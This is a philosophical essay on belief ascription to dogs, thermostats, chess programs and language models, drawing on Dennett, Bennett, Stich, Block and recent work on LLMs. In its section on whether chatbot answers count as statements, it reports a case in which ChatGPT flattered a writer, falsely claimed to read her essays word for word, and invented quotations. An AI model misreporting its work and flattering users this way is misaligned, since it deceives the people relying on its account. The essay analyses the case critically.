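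The comparison answers the worry about abstract objects but not the worry about parts. A creature can be in a remarkable number of different belief states and move sensibly between them, which needs explaining in a way that a stone's range of possible weights does not. Stanley thinks that Field replied persuasively to some of Stalnaker's criticisms. Still, Angus's map has parts too. If it can show London to the south of Edinburgh, it could also show Edinburgh to the south of London. So the fact that the abilities to think related thoughts come together supports structured inner states, but it doesn't prove that those states are sentences. Sentences have an advantage over maps for beliefs such as that the cat is either in the oak or not in the garden at all, because "either" and "not" are hard to draw. Dogs and people may differ in how often they need such beliefs, so they may also differ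 in how they store them.

### Speaks and public language

In their usual forms, both accounts treat the mental content of individuals as more basic than the meaning of public words. Speaks argues that this order is wrong for creatures like us. On his view, which he calls communitarian, many of a person's beliefs consist partly in facts about the public language they speak. He supports this view by trying to refute the alternatives one at a time, including Stalnaker's theory.

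One of his arguments is that appealing to optimal conditions to solve the disjunction problem creates another problem. Suppose that, under optimal conditions, the dog would be in its present state because the cat is in the oak. If the dog's eyes had been bad, it might not have got into that state, so it would also be in the state because the cat is in the oak *and conditions are optimal*. By Stalnaker's condition, any creature that believes something about a cat therefore also believes that its own conditions are optimal. Stipulating that beliefs cannot have this content, or be about anything optimal conditions involve, such as having working eyes, would leave the theory unable to explain how people sometimes believe that their eyes are working.

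The argument seems to succeed against the view that indication and action together are sufficient to fix the content of a belief. In 1990 Stalnaker was more cautious and claimed only that a belief must *at least* tend to carry information of the right kind. Because this condition is only necessary, it doesn't add unwanted beliefs, and it still excludes the hypothesis that Mary is angry at Albert. But we no longer have a complete account of what gives a belief its content.

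Another example is a problem even for the cautious version. A confused man believes that his brain consists entirely of silicon. For his state to indicate this, it must be possible for him to be in the same state because his brain really is silicon. If the state is a state of ordinary brain tissue, this is impossible. Stalnaker could try to identify the state by its role instead of its material, but Speaks doubts that Stalnaker could specify the role without first knowing which states count as the same.

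Speaks also argues that too many beliefs will fit a creature's actions, even if we require the state that indicates something to help cause the action. Suppose a bald baseball player is running towards the fence with his glove out. A state of his brain indicates that the ball will land by the fence, while a reflection on his bare scalp indicates that the ball is about to hit him. We could say that he wants to catch the ball and believes that it will land by the fence, or that he wants it to hit him as he runs and believes that it will. The causal requirement rules out the second interpretation, because the reflection doesn't cause him to run. Speaks therefore gives another example, in which a man's skin temperature indicates that the air is at 97.6°F and helps to cause him to look for an air-conditioned room. It seems to follow that he believes that it is 97.6°F outside, though he has no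 idea of the exact temperature.

There is a fairly good reply to the revised example. Stalnaker says that a disposition to act can itself carry information when it depends systematically on the environment. The man would look for a cool room at 98°F just as he would at 99°F, so his disposition to do so indicates that it is hot but not the exact temperature. We can test this by changing the temperature a little and watching him, much as we would move the oak to learn what the dog is following.

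Even if all of Speaks's objections succeeded, they would not by themselves show that belief depends on public language. The problem with optimal conditions arises for the dog as much as for Mary, and giving Mary a language doesn't remove it. Speaks bases belief on the contents of perceptions, on dispositions to act, and on the meanings of expressions in the creature's linguistic community, "if any", so his account allows animals to have beliefs. But he takes the contents of perceptions as given, and anyone who tries to explain them may face the same difficulties.

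Speaks's positive claim is strongest for beliefs that we get from other people. Stalnaker discusses an example used by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which someone hears that Balzac was married in Berdichev, a town they know nothing else about. They now believe something about Berdichev, but only because their informant's word stands for that town. If the word had stood for Novokuznetsk, the same inner state would have been a belief about Novokuznetsk. Balzac's wife could believe the same thing about the wedding without relying on anyone's words. Stalnaker treats the hearer's belief as a special case, in which words are part of how the information normally arrives. Speaks would say that many human beliefs are of this kind. Both can be right about the example, and neither view gives us a reason to deny that the dog has beliefs.

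### Do the failed criteria favour the pragmatic picture?

Ciecierski ends his survey of linguistic criteria by suggesting that their failure indirectly supports the pragmatic picture over its rival, the linguistic picture. His reason is that the linguistic view, which tries to pick out intentional states by features of the sentences that report them, is a fairly important part of the linguistic picture, though he concedes that the view is much less ambitious.

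A result supports one theory over another only if it is more likely on the first than on the second. Fodor's theory gives us no reason to expect that English sentences about belief should share a logical mark that no other English sentences have. Fodor holds that there are sentences in the head. The sentences we use to report beliefs belong to a different language, serve other purposes, and have verbs that developed long before anyone had a theory of the brain. Fodor can accept that modal sentences are opaque and that de re reports are transparent without changing his account of what a belief is. The failure of Chisholm's marks is therefore what we might expect on either theory.

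De re reports are a problem for some versions of the linguistic picture. If belief reports describe the structure of a subject's inner sentences, or of the sentences the subject would utter, it should be hard to report a belief correctly in words that correspond to nothing in those sentences. De re reports routinely do this. The translation test also rules out every subject without a language before we have looked at what the subject does. Ciecierski's examples have some force here, but they count against a theory of reports combined with a theory of states, and Fodor can give up the theory of reports.

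Only evidence about the states themselves can help decide between the pictures. The behaviour of the maze rats is such evidence, because they seem to recombine what they have learned about food, whereas the grammar of "believes" is not. The rats' behaviour does not settle the matter, because a map with a movable mark for chocolate could be rearranged as easily as a sentence.

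## Thermostats, chess programs and how much behaviour is enough

If beliefs are states that help to explain what a creature does, we need to know how much behaviour a system must show to count as having beliefs. Malcolm's dog seems to show enough. But people also say that a chess computer wants to protect its queen, or that a thermostat thinks the room is cold, and these descriptions often lead to correct predictions.

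### The chess computer and the three stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move, which he called stances.

In the physical stance, we predict an object's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. An engineer could in principle trace the effects of each keystroke through the circuits until the computer printed its reply, but the calculation would be hopelessly long. People mostly use this stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer full of flood water won't work.

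From the design stance, we assume that each part of a thing will perform its function. We can predict, without examining the metal, that a typewriter's bell will ring near the margin. Someone who knew a chess program's instructions could follow them to predict its next move. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of the time were too complex for even their designers to do this.

When we take the intentional stance, we also assume that the design is good. A player credits the computer with goals, such as checkmate and winning pieces, and with information about the board. Then she asks which move would be most rational. If her knight is attacking the computer's queen, she predicts that the computer will save it. She may be wrong if the program has a weakness, or if she is too poor a player to find the best move.

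Dennett calls something an intentional system if we can at least sometimes explain and predict its behaviour in this way. The definition does not require the system to really have beliefs. We could speak of the computer's "information store" instead of its beliefs and make exactly the same predictions. One person can take the intentional stance when she plays against the computer, the design stance when she improves the program and the physical stance when she repairs the circuits, without contradicting herself. Dennett writes that the decision to take the intentional stance "is pragmatic, and is not intrinsically right or wrong".

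We take this stance towards animals too. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without having studied mice. The prediction doesn't rely on a theory of how mice work, so its success doesn't confirm one. Dennett makes the same point about people. He would bet that more than nine hundred out of a thousand American mathematicians would say that seven times five is thirty-five, but he would learn nothing about how they multiply from winning the bet.

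### What the substitution mark does for Dennett

In a footnote, Dennett treats intentionality as a feature of idioms. An idiom is intentional if it has the substitution mark (swapping one term for another that refers to the same thing can change whether the sentence is true), or if we cannot apply logical quantifiers such as "there is something that" to its objects in the usual way. "The computer wants to save its queen" has the mark. Even if the queen is the only piece with a chipped crown, it would be odd to say that the computer wants to save the piece with the chipped crown.

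Dennett uses predictive success, not the mark, to decide which things are intentional systems. He uses the mark to inspect theories. A psychologist who says that one part of the brain sends a "message" to another has assumed that something in the brain can understand messages, so she has not yet explained understanding. Dennett calls this taking out a loan of intelligence. She can repay it only by replacing the reader of the message with mechanisms that do the same job without understanding anything. He writes that "there a little man is concealed" wherever a theory depends on intentional vocabulary, which means that the loan is still unpaid.

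Dennett hoped that someone would find a purely formal criterion for detecting these loans. The failures of Chisholm's marks make this unlikely, since "It is contingent that the number of planets is eight" is opaque but doesn't presuppose a little man. But a theorist who can recognise talk of messages and commands doesn't need a formal criterion, and Dennett relies on general agreement about particular cases. His use of opacity is also safer than using it to find minds, because he is looking for what a theory has left unexplained.

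### McCarthy's thermostat

The American computer scientist John McCarthy was willing to ascribe beliefs to much simpler machines. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argued that this is sometimes correct, if done conservatively, and sometimes necessary to express what we know about a machine's state. A chess player, for instance, may know that the computer has noticed the threat to its queen without knowing how the program records this.

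McCarthy held that a thermostat could have three beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot, or all right. He did not credit it with beliefs about its own beliefs, which he thought a program would need in order to reason about what it doesn't know. He preferred to consider mental qualities one at a time, because a definition of "mind" that included most human qualities would exclude every existing machine, and we would learn nothing about them from it.

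McCarthy admitted that we can understand a thermostat without mentioning beliefs, but he defended ascribing them by comparison with arithmetic. Nobody needs numbers to count no things or one thing, but the number system works better with zero and one included. That is a good reason to include zero because zero obeys the same laws of addition as other numbers. It is less clear that a thermostat's states obey the same laws as other beliefs. Someone who believes that the room is too cold may light a fire, put on a jumper or, if she wants her guests to leave, do nothing. A thermostat meets Stalnaker's two conditions in a minimal way, since its sensor indicates the temperature and guides what it does, and turning the dial is a little like changing what it wants. But whatever the setting, its "belief" that the room is too cold can only lead it to switch on the heating.

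### Stich's criticism

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, objects both to the assumption of rationality and to Dennett's indifference to what happens inside a system.

Strictly, taking the intentional stance means crediting a system with all the beliefs it ought to have, including everything that follows from its other beliefs. People fall well short of this. Dennett said that when a prediction fails, we first look for information the system lacked or a goal we didn't expect. But if a boy at a lemonade stand gives him the wrong change, Stich supposes that the boy is bad at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. Dennett sometimes answered that talk of belief breaks down when people are irrational and that we have to move to the design stance. This seems wrong, since we can easily describe a man who has miscalculated his bank balance in terms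 of his beliefs.

Dennett also considered starting from ideal rationality and adding particular failings, an approach that Stich prefers. Chess players do something like this. Against a program that looks only two moves ahead, a player may set a three-move trap with a pawn as bait and predict that the program will take the pawn because it believes the pawn is safe. She is still ascribing a belief, though one that an ideal player would not have. Dennett had doubts about the approach and compared it to adding a rule to chess that permits a certain number of illegal moves per game.

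Stich also doubts that we know what a system *ought* to believe. Should a frog believe that there is an insect on its right, that there is food there, or only that flicking its tongue will put something tasty in its mouth? We can't answer by assuming that evolution favours true beliefs, because false ones can be useful. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids all similar food will be wrong about many harmless foods, but it may live longer.

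Stich's objection about the inside of a system starts from two robots Dennett imagined, both of which act just like a woman called Mary. Ruth's program closely copies Mary's mental processes, while Sally's produces the same actions by a different method. From the intentional stance, all three have the same beliefs. Dennett saw this as an advantage, because it makes discoveries about the brain very unlikely to show that people have no beliefs. Yet he conceded that we would change our minds about people who turned out to be puppets remotely controlled by Martians. Stich replies that the puppets would be as predictable as anyone else, so on Dennett's definition they would still have beliefs.

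A defender of Dennett could say that the intentional system is the puppet together with its Martian. That seems right, but we can reach this description only by asking what produces the behaviour. Stich thinks we should have asked that from the start. He takes beliefs to be internal states that help to cause behaviour, and he thinks a that-clause identifies such a state by its similarity to the one that would lead us to say the same words. On his view, if human brains turned out to contain no states of this kind, there would be no beliefs, however useful it was to talk about them.

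### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett took a position between these two. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, agrees with Dennett that ascriptions of belief have to explain behaviour, but denies that we are free to make them whenever we like. Chemistry offers deeper and more precise explanations of anything an animal does, so he asks why we should not always prefer them. His answer is that beliefs and desires can reveal a pattern that chemistry would miss. According to his unity condition, a system genuinely has intentional states only if some class of its inputs and outputs meets both of these requirements:

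- a single explanation by belief and desire covers the class, because on each occasion the system did what it thought would achieve a goal of one kind, G;
- no single mechanistic generalisation covers the class.

A mechanistic generalisation, such as "Whenever it smells fish, it snaps its jaws", links inputs of one sensory kind to movements of one motor kind, and allows variation in a few measurable respects. "Evidence that there is food nearby" is not a sensory kind, because a smell, a rustle and a glimpse of fur can all be evidence of food. Sensory kinds depend on the animal's senses, so if the animal could detect a faint smell on every occasion, the inputs would belong to one sensory kind even if people couldn't smell it.

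A chameleon seems to want a fly and to think that flicking out its tongue is the way to get it. Bennett expects thoughtful people to respond "Oh, so that's all it was!" if they learn that the fly's position simply fixes the direction and timing of the movement. He takes this response as evidence for his condition. Davidson understood him to mean that an animal could lose its beliefs when we discovered the mechanism. Bennett answers that it matters whether there is a single mechanism, not whether we know about it.

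Christopher Peacocke, a British philosopher, objected that the condition rules out beliefs in any creature with only one way of catching flies. Bennett replied that this is the right result if the creature also responds to only one kind of stimulus. He added that a creature meets the condition if it makes the same movement in response to many unrelated clues. *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (Bennett, 1990) gives the example of an animal that always makes the same warning call in response to many different signs of a predator.

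The condition also helps us choose a that-clause. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, imagines an animal that cries out whenever a dark patch appears in a clear sky. An experimenter might find that dozens of other stimuli produce the same cry. If the stimuli have nothing in common except that each is evidence of a predator, we may say that the animal believes *that there is a predator nearby*. The variety of unrelated links gives us a reason to call the response a belief, which the behavioural substitution test did not.

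### A thermostat, a fox and a chess program

Take a thermostat that someone has set to 68°F.

1. The proposed goal is to keep the room near 68°F, and the thermostat does what it "thinks" will achieve this.
2. Its inputs are all temperatures of its own sensor.
3. Its outputs are all movements of one switch.
4. A single generalisation covers everything: the switch closes when the sensor cools to 66°F and opens when it warms to 70°F.
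5. The thermostat therefore fails the unity condition.

Bennett still thinks the thermostat is a better model of belief and desire than a vending machine described by the American philosopher Ned Block. The machine charges a dime for a Coke, so after someone inserts a nickel, it needs one more nickel. Block compared the machine's state at that point to wanting a nickel. Bennett objects that the machine does nothing to get the nickel, whereas the thermostat at least does something that warms the room.

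Now take a fox that gets food in several unrelated ways.

1. The proposed goal is food.
2. The fox hears a rustle under the snow and leaps, smells buried eggs and digs, and sees an open bin and climbs in.
3. The inputs are of different sensory kinds and the outputs of different motor kinds.
4. The occasions are alike in that each gives the fox evidence that something it can do will bring it food. (To allow for mistakes, we include occasions that merely resemble these, such as one when another fox has already taken the eggs.)
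5. If no lower-level description covers the same class, the fox meets the unity condition.

Bennett adds that the pattern must not be a coincidence. He imagines a man called Joe who hates about forty cities, each for its own reason. By chance, they are exactly the cities he knows whose governments have a ward system. The generalisation about ward systems is true, but it doesn't explain any of his hatreds or help us predict whether he will hate the next such city. In the fox's case, evolution favoured these links because they brought foxes food, so the fox probably has other links that do so too. It can also learn. Either fact gives us a reason to predict that it will look for food in ways we have never seen.

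These predictions would be useful even to someone who knew a great deal about brains. In Bennett's example, a predator threatens an animal whose movements a physiologist can predict almost perfectly. She can say that the animal will head for a tree and make climbing movements, but not whether it will hold on tightly enough to escape. An observer who explains the animal's behaviour by its beliefs and desires can predict that it will do something likely to save itself, but perhaps not whether it will climb, swim or lie still.

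A chess program is harder to classify. Consider a simple one that counts a pawn as 1 and a queen as 9. For each of its possible moves *m* and each possible reply *r*, it calculates a score *s*(*m*, *r*), the value of the pieces it would win minus the value of those it would lose. It then chooses the move with the highest value of

min*ᵣ* *s*(*m*, *r*),

which is the move whose worst outcome is best. Suppose its queen can take a pawn that a rook protects. If the opponent ignores the capture, the score is +1, but if the rook takes the queen it is 1 − 9 = −8. Retreating the queen to safety scores 0 at worst, so the program retreats. Its opponent may say that it wants to keep its queen and believes that the rook is protecting the pawn.

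Unlike the thermostat, the chess program passes by Bennett's definition, even though one rule produces all its moves, because he defines mechanistic generalisations by sensory and motor kinds. The positions in which the program saves its queen need have no arrangement of pieces in common, and it may save the queen by moving it, blocking the attack or capturing the attacker. In each case, though, the program has evidence that it would otherwise lose the queen. We could tighten the definition so that a rule for internal calculation also counts as a single mechanism, but then the fox would fail too if its brain chose actions by some general rule.

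Even so, the program is a much weaker case of belief than the fox. Everything it does is part of playing one game, and a short rule is enough to predict all of it. Dennett called the rationality of such machines "pinched and artificial". Bennett allows for intermediate cases, where talk of belief is "permissible but not very good", and that seems about right for this program.

### A machine that looks up every answer

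In 1981 Block described a different machine, meant to show that no amount of sensible behaviour is enough for intelligence. Its programmers list every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth. It could discuss cats and oaks as well as anyone, but it only matches strings of letters, and Block thought it no more intelligent than a toaster.

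Nobody could build it. If the person could make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, there would be 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ different conversations after twenty exchanges, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. A defender of Dennett can therefore say that any machine we actually meet must produce its conversation in some cleverer way. This is a good reason to treat conversation as evidence of intelligence. It doesn't answer Block, whose claim was about what intelligence consists in. Chess also provides a real example on a small scale. When seven or fewer pieces remain, programs can look up the right move in tables that other computers calculated in advance. An opponent who takes the intentional stance will correctly predict good moves, though at that stage the program is only consulting a table. (Language models hold conversations too, but not by searching a list of complete ones.)

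Block's machine meets the unity condition rather easily. Its table links a vast number of different inputs to different outputs, and the links have only one thing in common, which is that each reply makes sense. The single rule "find a match and print the next line" covers them all, but we cannot predict any reply from it without the table. The pattern is not a coincidence either, because the programmers chose each line for its good sense. The machine never learns, but this does not matter, because Bennett accepts that we could explain an animal's behaviour by its beliefs and desires even if experience never changed its responses, provided that evolution or a designer had given it those responses to serve a goal.

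Bennett need not ascribe beliefs to the machine, because he offers his condition only as a necessary one. He suggests that a genuine believer's inner workings may also need to overlap, so that two responses serving the same goal are more likely to share physical parts. Block's machine lacks this kind of organisation. All its entries use the same search procedure, but two replies about cats have no more in common inside the machine than a reply about cats and one about taxes. The suggestion handles Block's example well, but it concedes his main point that behaviour is not all that matters.

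### Directedness in glass and acid

Martin and Pfeifer argue that physical dispositions have the usual marks of intentionality. If so, what, if anything, does a belief have that a pane of glass lacks? Besides Chisholm's marks, they considered two others, which Place tests on his own examples. John Searle's mark is that we have to describe a state by what it is directed at. Joe's desire to eat an apple is directed at his eating one, and a pane's fragility is directed at its breaking. Elizabeth Anscombe's mark is that what the state is directed at can be indefinite in ways that no actual thing is. Joe may want an apple of no particular size, and the pane is liable to break, but not into any particular number of pieces.

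Anyone who explains belief by its part in action can agree with Place that all dispositions are directed without granting the pane a mind, because a belief must do more than be directed at a possible event. A stone, a slammed door or boiling water may crack the pane, but in each case it breaks because the stress exceeds its strength. That single physical generalisation covers every case, and nothing about the pane corresponds to doing what it thinks will make it break.

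Place distinguishes minds from other things by how they reach their goals. An animal, unlike a falling stone, detects when it has gone off course and adjusts. Thermostats also make corrections, so he adds that animals select their own goals, while a human designer selects the thermostat's. In his view, only animals could select their own goals until the recent arrival of intelligent machines. The origin of the goal seems less important than he suggests. Evolution gave the fox its interest in food, and Bennett treats evolution and design alike. A better reason to distinguish the fox from the thermostat is that the fox can abandon a meal to escape from a dog.

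According to Place, opacity doesn't help to draw this line either, because it is a sign that we are quoting what the subject would say. If a dog called Joe is pleased that Victor has returned, and Victor is the Bishop of Sodor and Man, we may say that Joe is pleased that the Bishop of Sodor and Man has returned. We could not say this of a human friend who didn't know that Victor was the bishop. Place goes too far if he means that every description of Victor would suit the dog equally well, since an experiment might show that it responds to his smell and not his face. But he is right that nobody would take the remark to imply that the dog knows what a bishop is.

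### Usefulness, fact and degree

Dennett in 1971 treats whether something has beliefs as a question of usefulness, and declines to ask whether it *really* has them. The answer isn't arbitrary, because a player who refuses to take the intentional stance will probably lose to the chess computer, whatever she thinks of its mind. Usefulness also comes in degrees, since the stance can be more or less successful. McCarthy emphasises usefulness too, but he holds that an ascription can be correct. For him there is a fact about whether a thermostat has beliefs, though having them requires very little.

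For Stich, whether a system has a belief is a fact about its internal states, although the words we use to describe beliefs can be vague. In an example he discusses, Jacques shoots a fellow Frenchman in Trafalgar Square, Sherlock arrests him, Tom reads about it in the *Times* and Boris reads about it in *Pravda*. All four believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square. Dennett argued that they have too little in common to share an inner state, and that beliefs are therefore useful abstractions. Stich replies that their states need only be similar enough for the purposes of the conversation.

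For Bennett, whether one mechanism or thousands lie behind a pattern of behaviour is a fact that doesn't depend on what anyone finds useful to say, but there is no exact number of mechanisms at which beliefs begin. He also accepts that when the evidence doesn't settle which of two slightly different beliefs an animal has, there may be no fact about which it has. Two people could therefore agree about everything a chess program does and how it works, yet disagree about whether to call its states beliefs, without either having overlooked anything.

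## Language models, which produce our language

Every report of a dog's beliefs fails the translation test, because the dog has no sentence for the that-clause to translate. Language models, however, produce sentences in our language. If we ask one where the Eiffel Tower is, it answers "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", so the report "The model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" seems to pass without any translation. But a system that was merely good at producing sentences would give the same answer, so we have to ask what passing the test shows.

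Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, describes the core of such a system as a function that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability for each token that might come next. A chatbot picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. Developers train the function by adjusting a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until it predicts the next token well across a huge collection of text. They usually train it further to give replies that human raters prefer.

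We say a model *affirms* a sentence if it answers yes when asked whether the sentence is true. The term describes the model's output and leaves open whether the model asserts or believes anything.

### Three questions for a model

Olafson's criterion permits swapping A for B in a belief report only if the subject would sincerely use A and knows that A and B are equivalent. We can ask a language model whether it meets these conditions, which we can't do with a dog. Let A be "George Eliot", B be "Mary Ann Evans", the novelist's real name, and C be "the author of *Middlemarch*".

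1. In a new conversation, ask whether George Eliot is the author of *Middlemarch* ("A is C").
2. In another new conversation, ask whether George Eliot is Mary Ann Evans ("A is B").
3. In a third, ask whether Mary Ann Evans is the author of *Middlemarch* ("B is C").

The conversations have to be separate because a chatbot's input includes everything earlier in the same conversation. If the tester asked all three questions in one conversation, the model could reach the third answer by combining two sentences already in its input. The tester should also vary the wording and ask some questions whose answer is no, such as whether Mary Ann Evans wrote *Jane Eyre*, in case the model says yes to everything.

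| "A is C" | "A is B" | "B is C" | What the answers suggest | What they do not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | We can use either name in reports about the model | That it inferred the third answer, since its training text may contain all three sentences |
| Yes | No | No | The names are not interchangeable, as with Lois | That it takes Eliot and Evans to be two women, since it may hardly have met the second name |
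| Yes | Yes | No | It has two premises and does not combine them | That it has no beliefs, since people also fail to combine what they know |
| Yes | No | Yes | It has the third answer from another source | That the swap is legitimate, since someone who thought two women wrote the book together would answer in the same way |

The second row has the pattern that made belief reports look opaque. We can learn from Lois's answers how she thinks of Superman because we already take her to have beliefs. But a list with the first sentence and not the other two would produce the same pattern, and nobody would say the list has a point of view. The first row is not a sign of belief either, because an online encyclopedia that redirects readers from one name to the other would also give the right result three times.

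A stricter tester could invent a novelist with two names, train the model on documents that use both, and leave out every sentence of the form "B is C". A correct third answer would be evidence that the model had combined two things it had learned. Combining them still falls short of belief, but a list of sentences could not do it.

These questions differ from tests of how well a model handles the word "believes", such as those Mirac Suzgun and colleagues ran in 2025. In one, a user mentions a false belief of his own and asks whether he believes it. The right answer is yes, but models often corrected the belief instead. A model that does this is bad at reporting other people's beliefs. To infer that the model has no beliefs itself, one would have to agree with Davidson that a believer must have the concept of belief. And a program with a simple rule for the word "believes" could get every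 question right without believing anything.

### Changing the name or the language

Researchers have run large experiments that resemble parts of this test. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) examines whether models "know" that different expressions refer to the same thing, which is Olafson's second condition. Its example is a rugby team called both "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby". One name can also refer to different people, as "Obama" can refer to Barack or Michelle. A tester who ignored this might call a model inconsistent when it had taken the name in two ways.

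Other researchers change the language of the question. Von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, assembled 60,000 facts in 12 languages and report that models trained mainly on English often fail to express in other languages what they have learned. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) covers the models Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B and Llama 4 Maverick. For each fact, the researchers collected ten answers at each of two randomness settings, varied the wording, and compared how often each answer came up in different languages. They describe the models' behaviour across languages as "systematically unstable". Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, found that consistency also varies with language family and script.

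We expect someone fluent in two languages to give the same answer in both. Kripke's Pierre is an exception because he has two names for London and doesn't connect them. Models seem to have a similar problem. According to *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025), a model hardly ever gives consistent answers across languages if it represents the things in question differently in each. Prompts that improved this alignment also made the answers more consistent, much as Pierre would revise his opinions if someone told him that Londres is London.

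A model may have a belief even if its answers are inconsistent. Kripke's principle linking assent to belief applies only to competent speakers, and a model may not be competent in Bulgarian. Inconsistency counts against belief only in languages that the model otherwise handles well.

How we measure consistency also matters. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) measures it as the fraction of claims a model judges correctly in English that it also judges correctly in another language. If a model gets 80 claims right in English and 60 of those right in Swahili, it scores 75%. The measure excludes shared errors because otherwise a model that was wrong about everything in both languages could get a perfect score. This makes sense for fact-checking, but shared errors are particularly interesting to someone looking for beliefs, as the mistake of Malcolm's dog was. Correct answers in two languages may come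 from separate texts that both happen to be accurate. If a model names the same wrong birthplace for a composer in both languages, it is more likely that a single state produced both answers, unless the mistake spread from one language to the other in the training text.

*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) describes a suitable check. Because a perfectly accurate model must also be perfectly consistent, it compares methods for improving consistency separately for pairs of answers that are both right, both wrong, or one right and one wrong.

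Any such study also has to decide when two answers are the same. The study of four models converted every answer into a standard English form before comparing them, so its results depend partly on the researchers' translations. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) reports that scores rose in every language when the researchers accepted alternative names for the correct answer. A model can therefore look inconsistent because the grader rejected another correct name for the same thing.

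Training can also produce agreement without much understanding. Von Rad and colleagues compared several training methods, and the gains from the one that improved consistency most in their tests did not carry over to answers in the model's own words. Passing a substitution or translation test is weaker evidence of belief if someone has trained the model to pass it.

### Whether the answers are statements

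The translation test requires sincere statements, and so far we have assumed that a model's answers qualify. But they may not be statements at all. Many philosophers, following Paul Grice, hold that people use language meaningfully only if they intend to communicate something. If that is right and chatbots have no such intentions, their sentences mean nothing, so there is nothing to translate.

Stone and Stojnić (2026) disagree in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. They hold that when a user asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for the capital of Spain and it outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its ordinary meaning and is true. In their view, this doesn't require Claude to have mental states or intentions, because human language already depends on social conventions and mechanical processes that can separate what someone's words mean from what they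 had in mind. They set aside whether Claude itself means anything by the sentence. If they are right, a model's sentence can be translated, but having a meaning is not enough to make it sincere, as the translation test requires.

Stone and Stojnić discuss a case from 2025 in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg gave ChatGPT links to her essays and asked it to help her choose some to send to a literary agent. It praised the essays and, when she became suspicious, claimed to be reading "every word". It then quoted lines that she had never written. Stone and Stojnić conclude that it had not retrieved the essays. We would think that a person who behaved like this was lying or badly confused, but a chatbot may do it because training on the preferences of human raters favours reassuring replies. An affirmation is poor evidence of belief if the system would probably have produced it whether or not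 it had the belief.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, the philosophers from whom Stone and Stojnić take the example about Madrid, argued in 2025 for a far bolder conclusion:

1. Chatbots such as ChatGPT understand questions and answer them.
2. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic correctly knows things about that topic, and anything that knows something believes it.
3. Answering a question is an action, and anything that acts has intentions and goals.
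4. So chatbots have knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

Cappelen and Dever base the first premise on observation. They say people are extremely good at telling what has a mind, since we rarely mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a machine, and users everywhere describe chatbots as understanding and answering them. They argue that we can trust these observations without a theory of understanding, just as biologists could find frogs before they had a theory of what makes something a frog. They treat conversation as evidence of a mind, not as what having a mind consists in. So an imaginary machine like Block's, which converses by looking up its replies, does not refute them. It shows that the evidence could mislead us, which they accept. They also deny that made-up answers count against a mind, since children make things up too.

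The argument relies on our good record at detecting minds. That record comes from a time when only humans could hold a long conversation, so it is weak evidence of how well we judge nonhumans that can hold one. Cappelen and Dever reply that we readily ascribe minds to fictional creatures with very strange bodies, but this shows only that we are willing to ascribe them, not that we would be right.

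The other weakness is that "answers" is ambiguous. If answering a question only means producing the correct reply, the first premise is obviously true, but the second is doubtful, because Chisholm's cash register also gives correct answers. If answering means performing a speech act with understanding, the second premise is plausible, but a sceptic will deny the first. Cappelen and Dever would say that we can simply see that Claude answers in the fuller sense. Fluent and accurate conversation on many topics is surely some evidence for this, but it needs support from other kinds of evidence.

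Shanahan is more cautious. He had written that a bare language model "does not really know anything", but he now says he did not intend this as a claim about the ultimate nature of such systems. He is asking when we can appropriately use the word "belief" without qualification. He thinks the word originally applies to situations in which someone finds something out by dealing with the world, and changes what they do and say as a result. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can go over and look, but a simple chatbot can't. It is natural to say that ChatGPT "thinks" you wrote a certain paper, and this may help us predict what it will output next, but for Shanahan the word does not yet have its full sense.

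People hold many beliefs they have never checked, such as that Balzac was married in Berdichev, but they have eyes and hands that they could use to check others, such as a belief about a pot. Shanahan accepts that less caution is needed as developers add pictures, web searches, the ability to run programs, and eventually a robot's camera and arms. His disagreement with Cappelen and Dever is therefore largely about how much besides conversation a system needs.

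### One number and sixteen answers

We might judge a witness's sincerity by what they do, but we can't do this with a chatbot that only produces text. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such a model's actions are not clearly distinct from its utterances. If it affirms one thing and later affirms the opposite, nothing it does outside the conversation shows which it believed. Still, we can ask it to make decisions and see whether they fit its statements.

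Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did this with nine models, using 500 cases in each of three areas. In one, the model read a patient's details and judged whether the patient should be tested for chronic kidney disease. In another, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf and judged whether a certain player was the werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

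They gave each model 16 prompts about every case. Three asked how likely something was, and the other thirteen asked for a decision. Some of the decisions were bets, in which the model would win *r* points if the event occurred and lose one point if it did not. If the model thinks that the event has probability *p*, a bet is worth taking when

*pr* > 1 − *p*, which means that *p* > 1/(*r* + 1).

With *r* set to 2, 4, 9 and 19, the model should bet if *p* is above 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5% respectively. Other prompts state the same four thresholds outright or set them by specifying how bad each of two kinds of error would be. If the model is consistent, a single probability would predict all twelve of its answers. For example, a model that consistently thought an event 25% likely would say no to the three prompts with a threshold of 33.3% and yes to the other nine.

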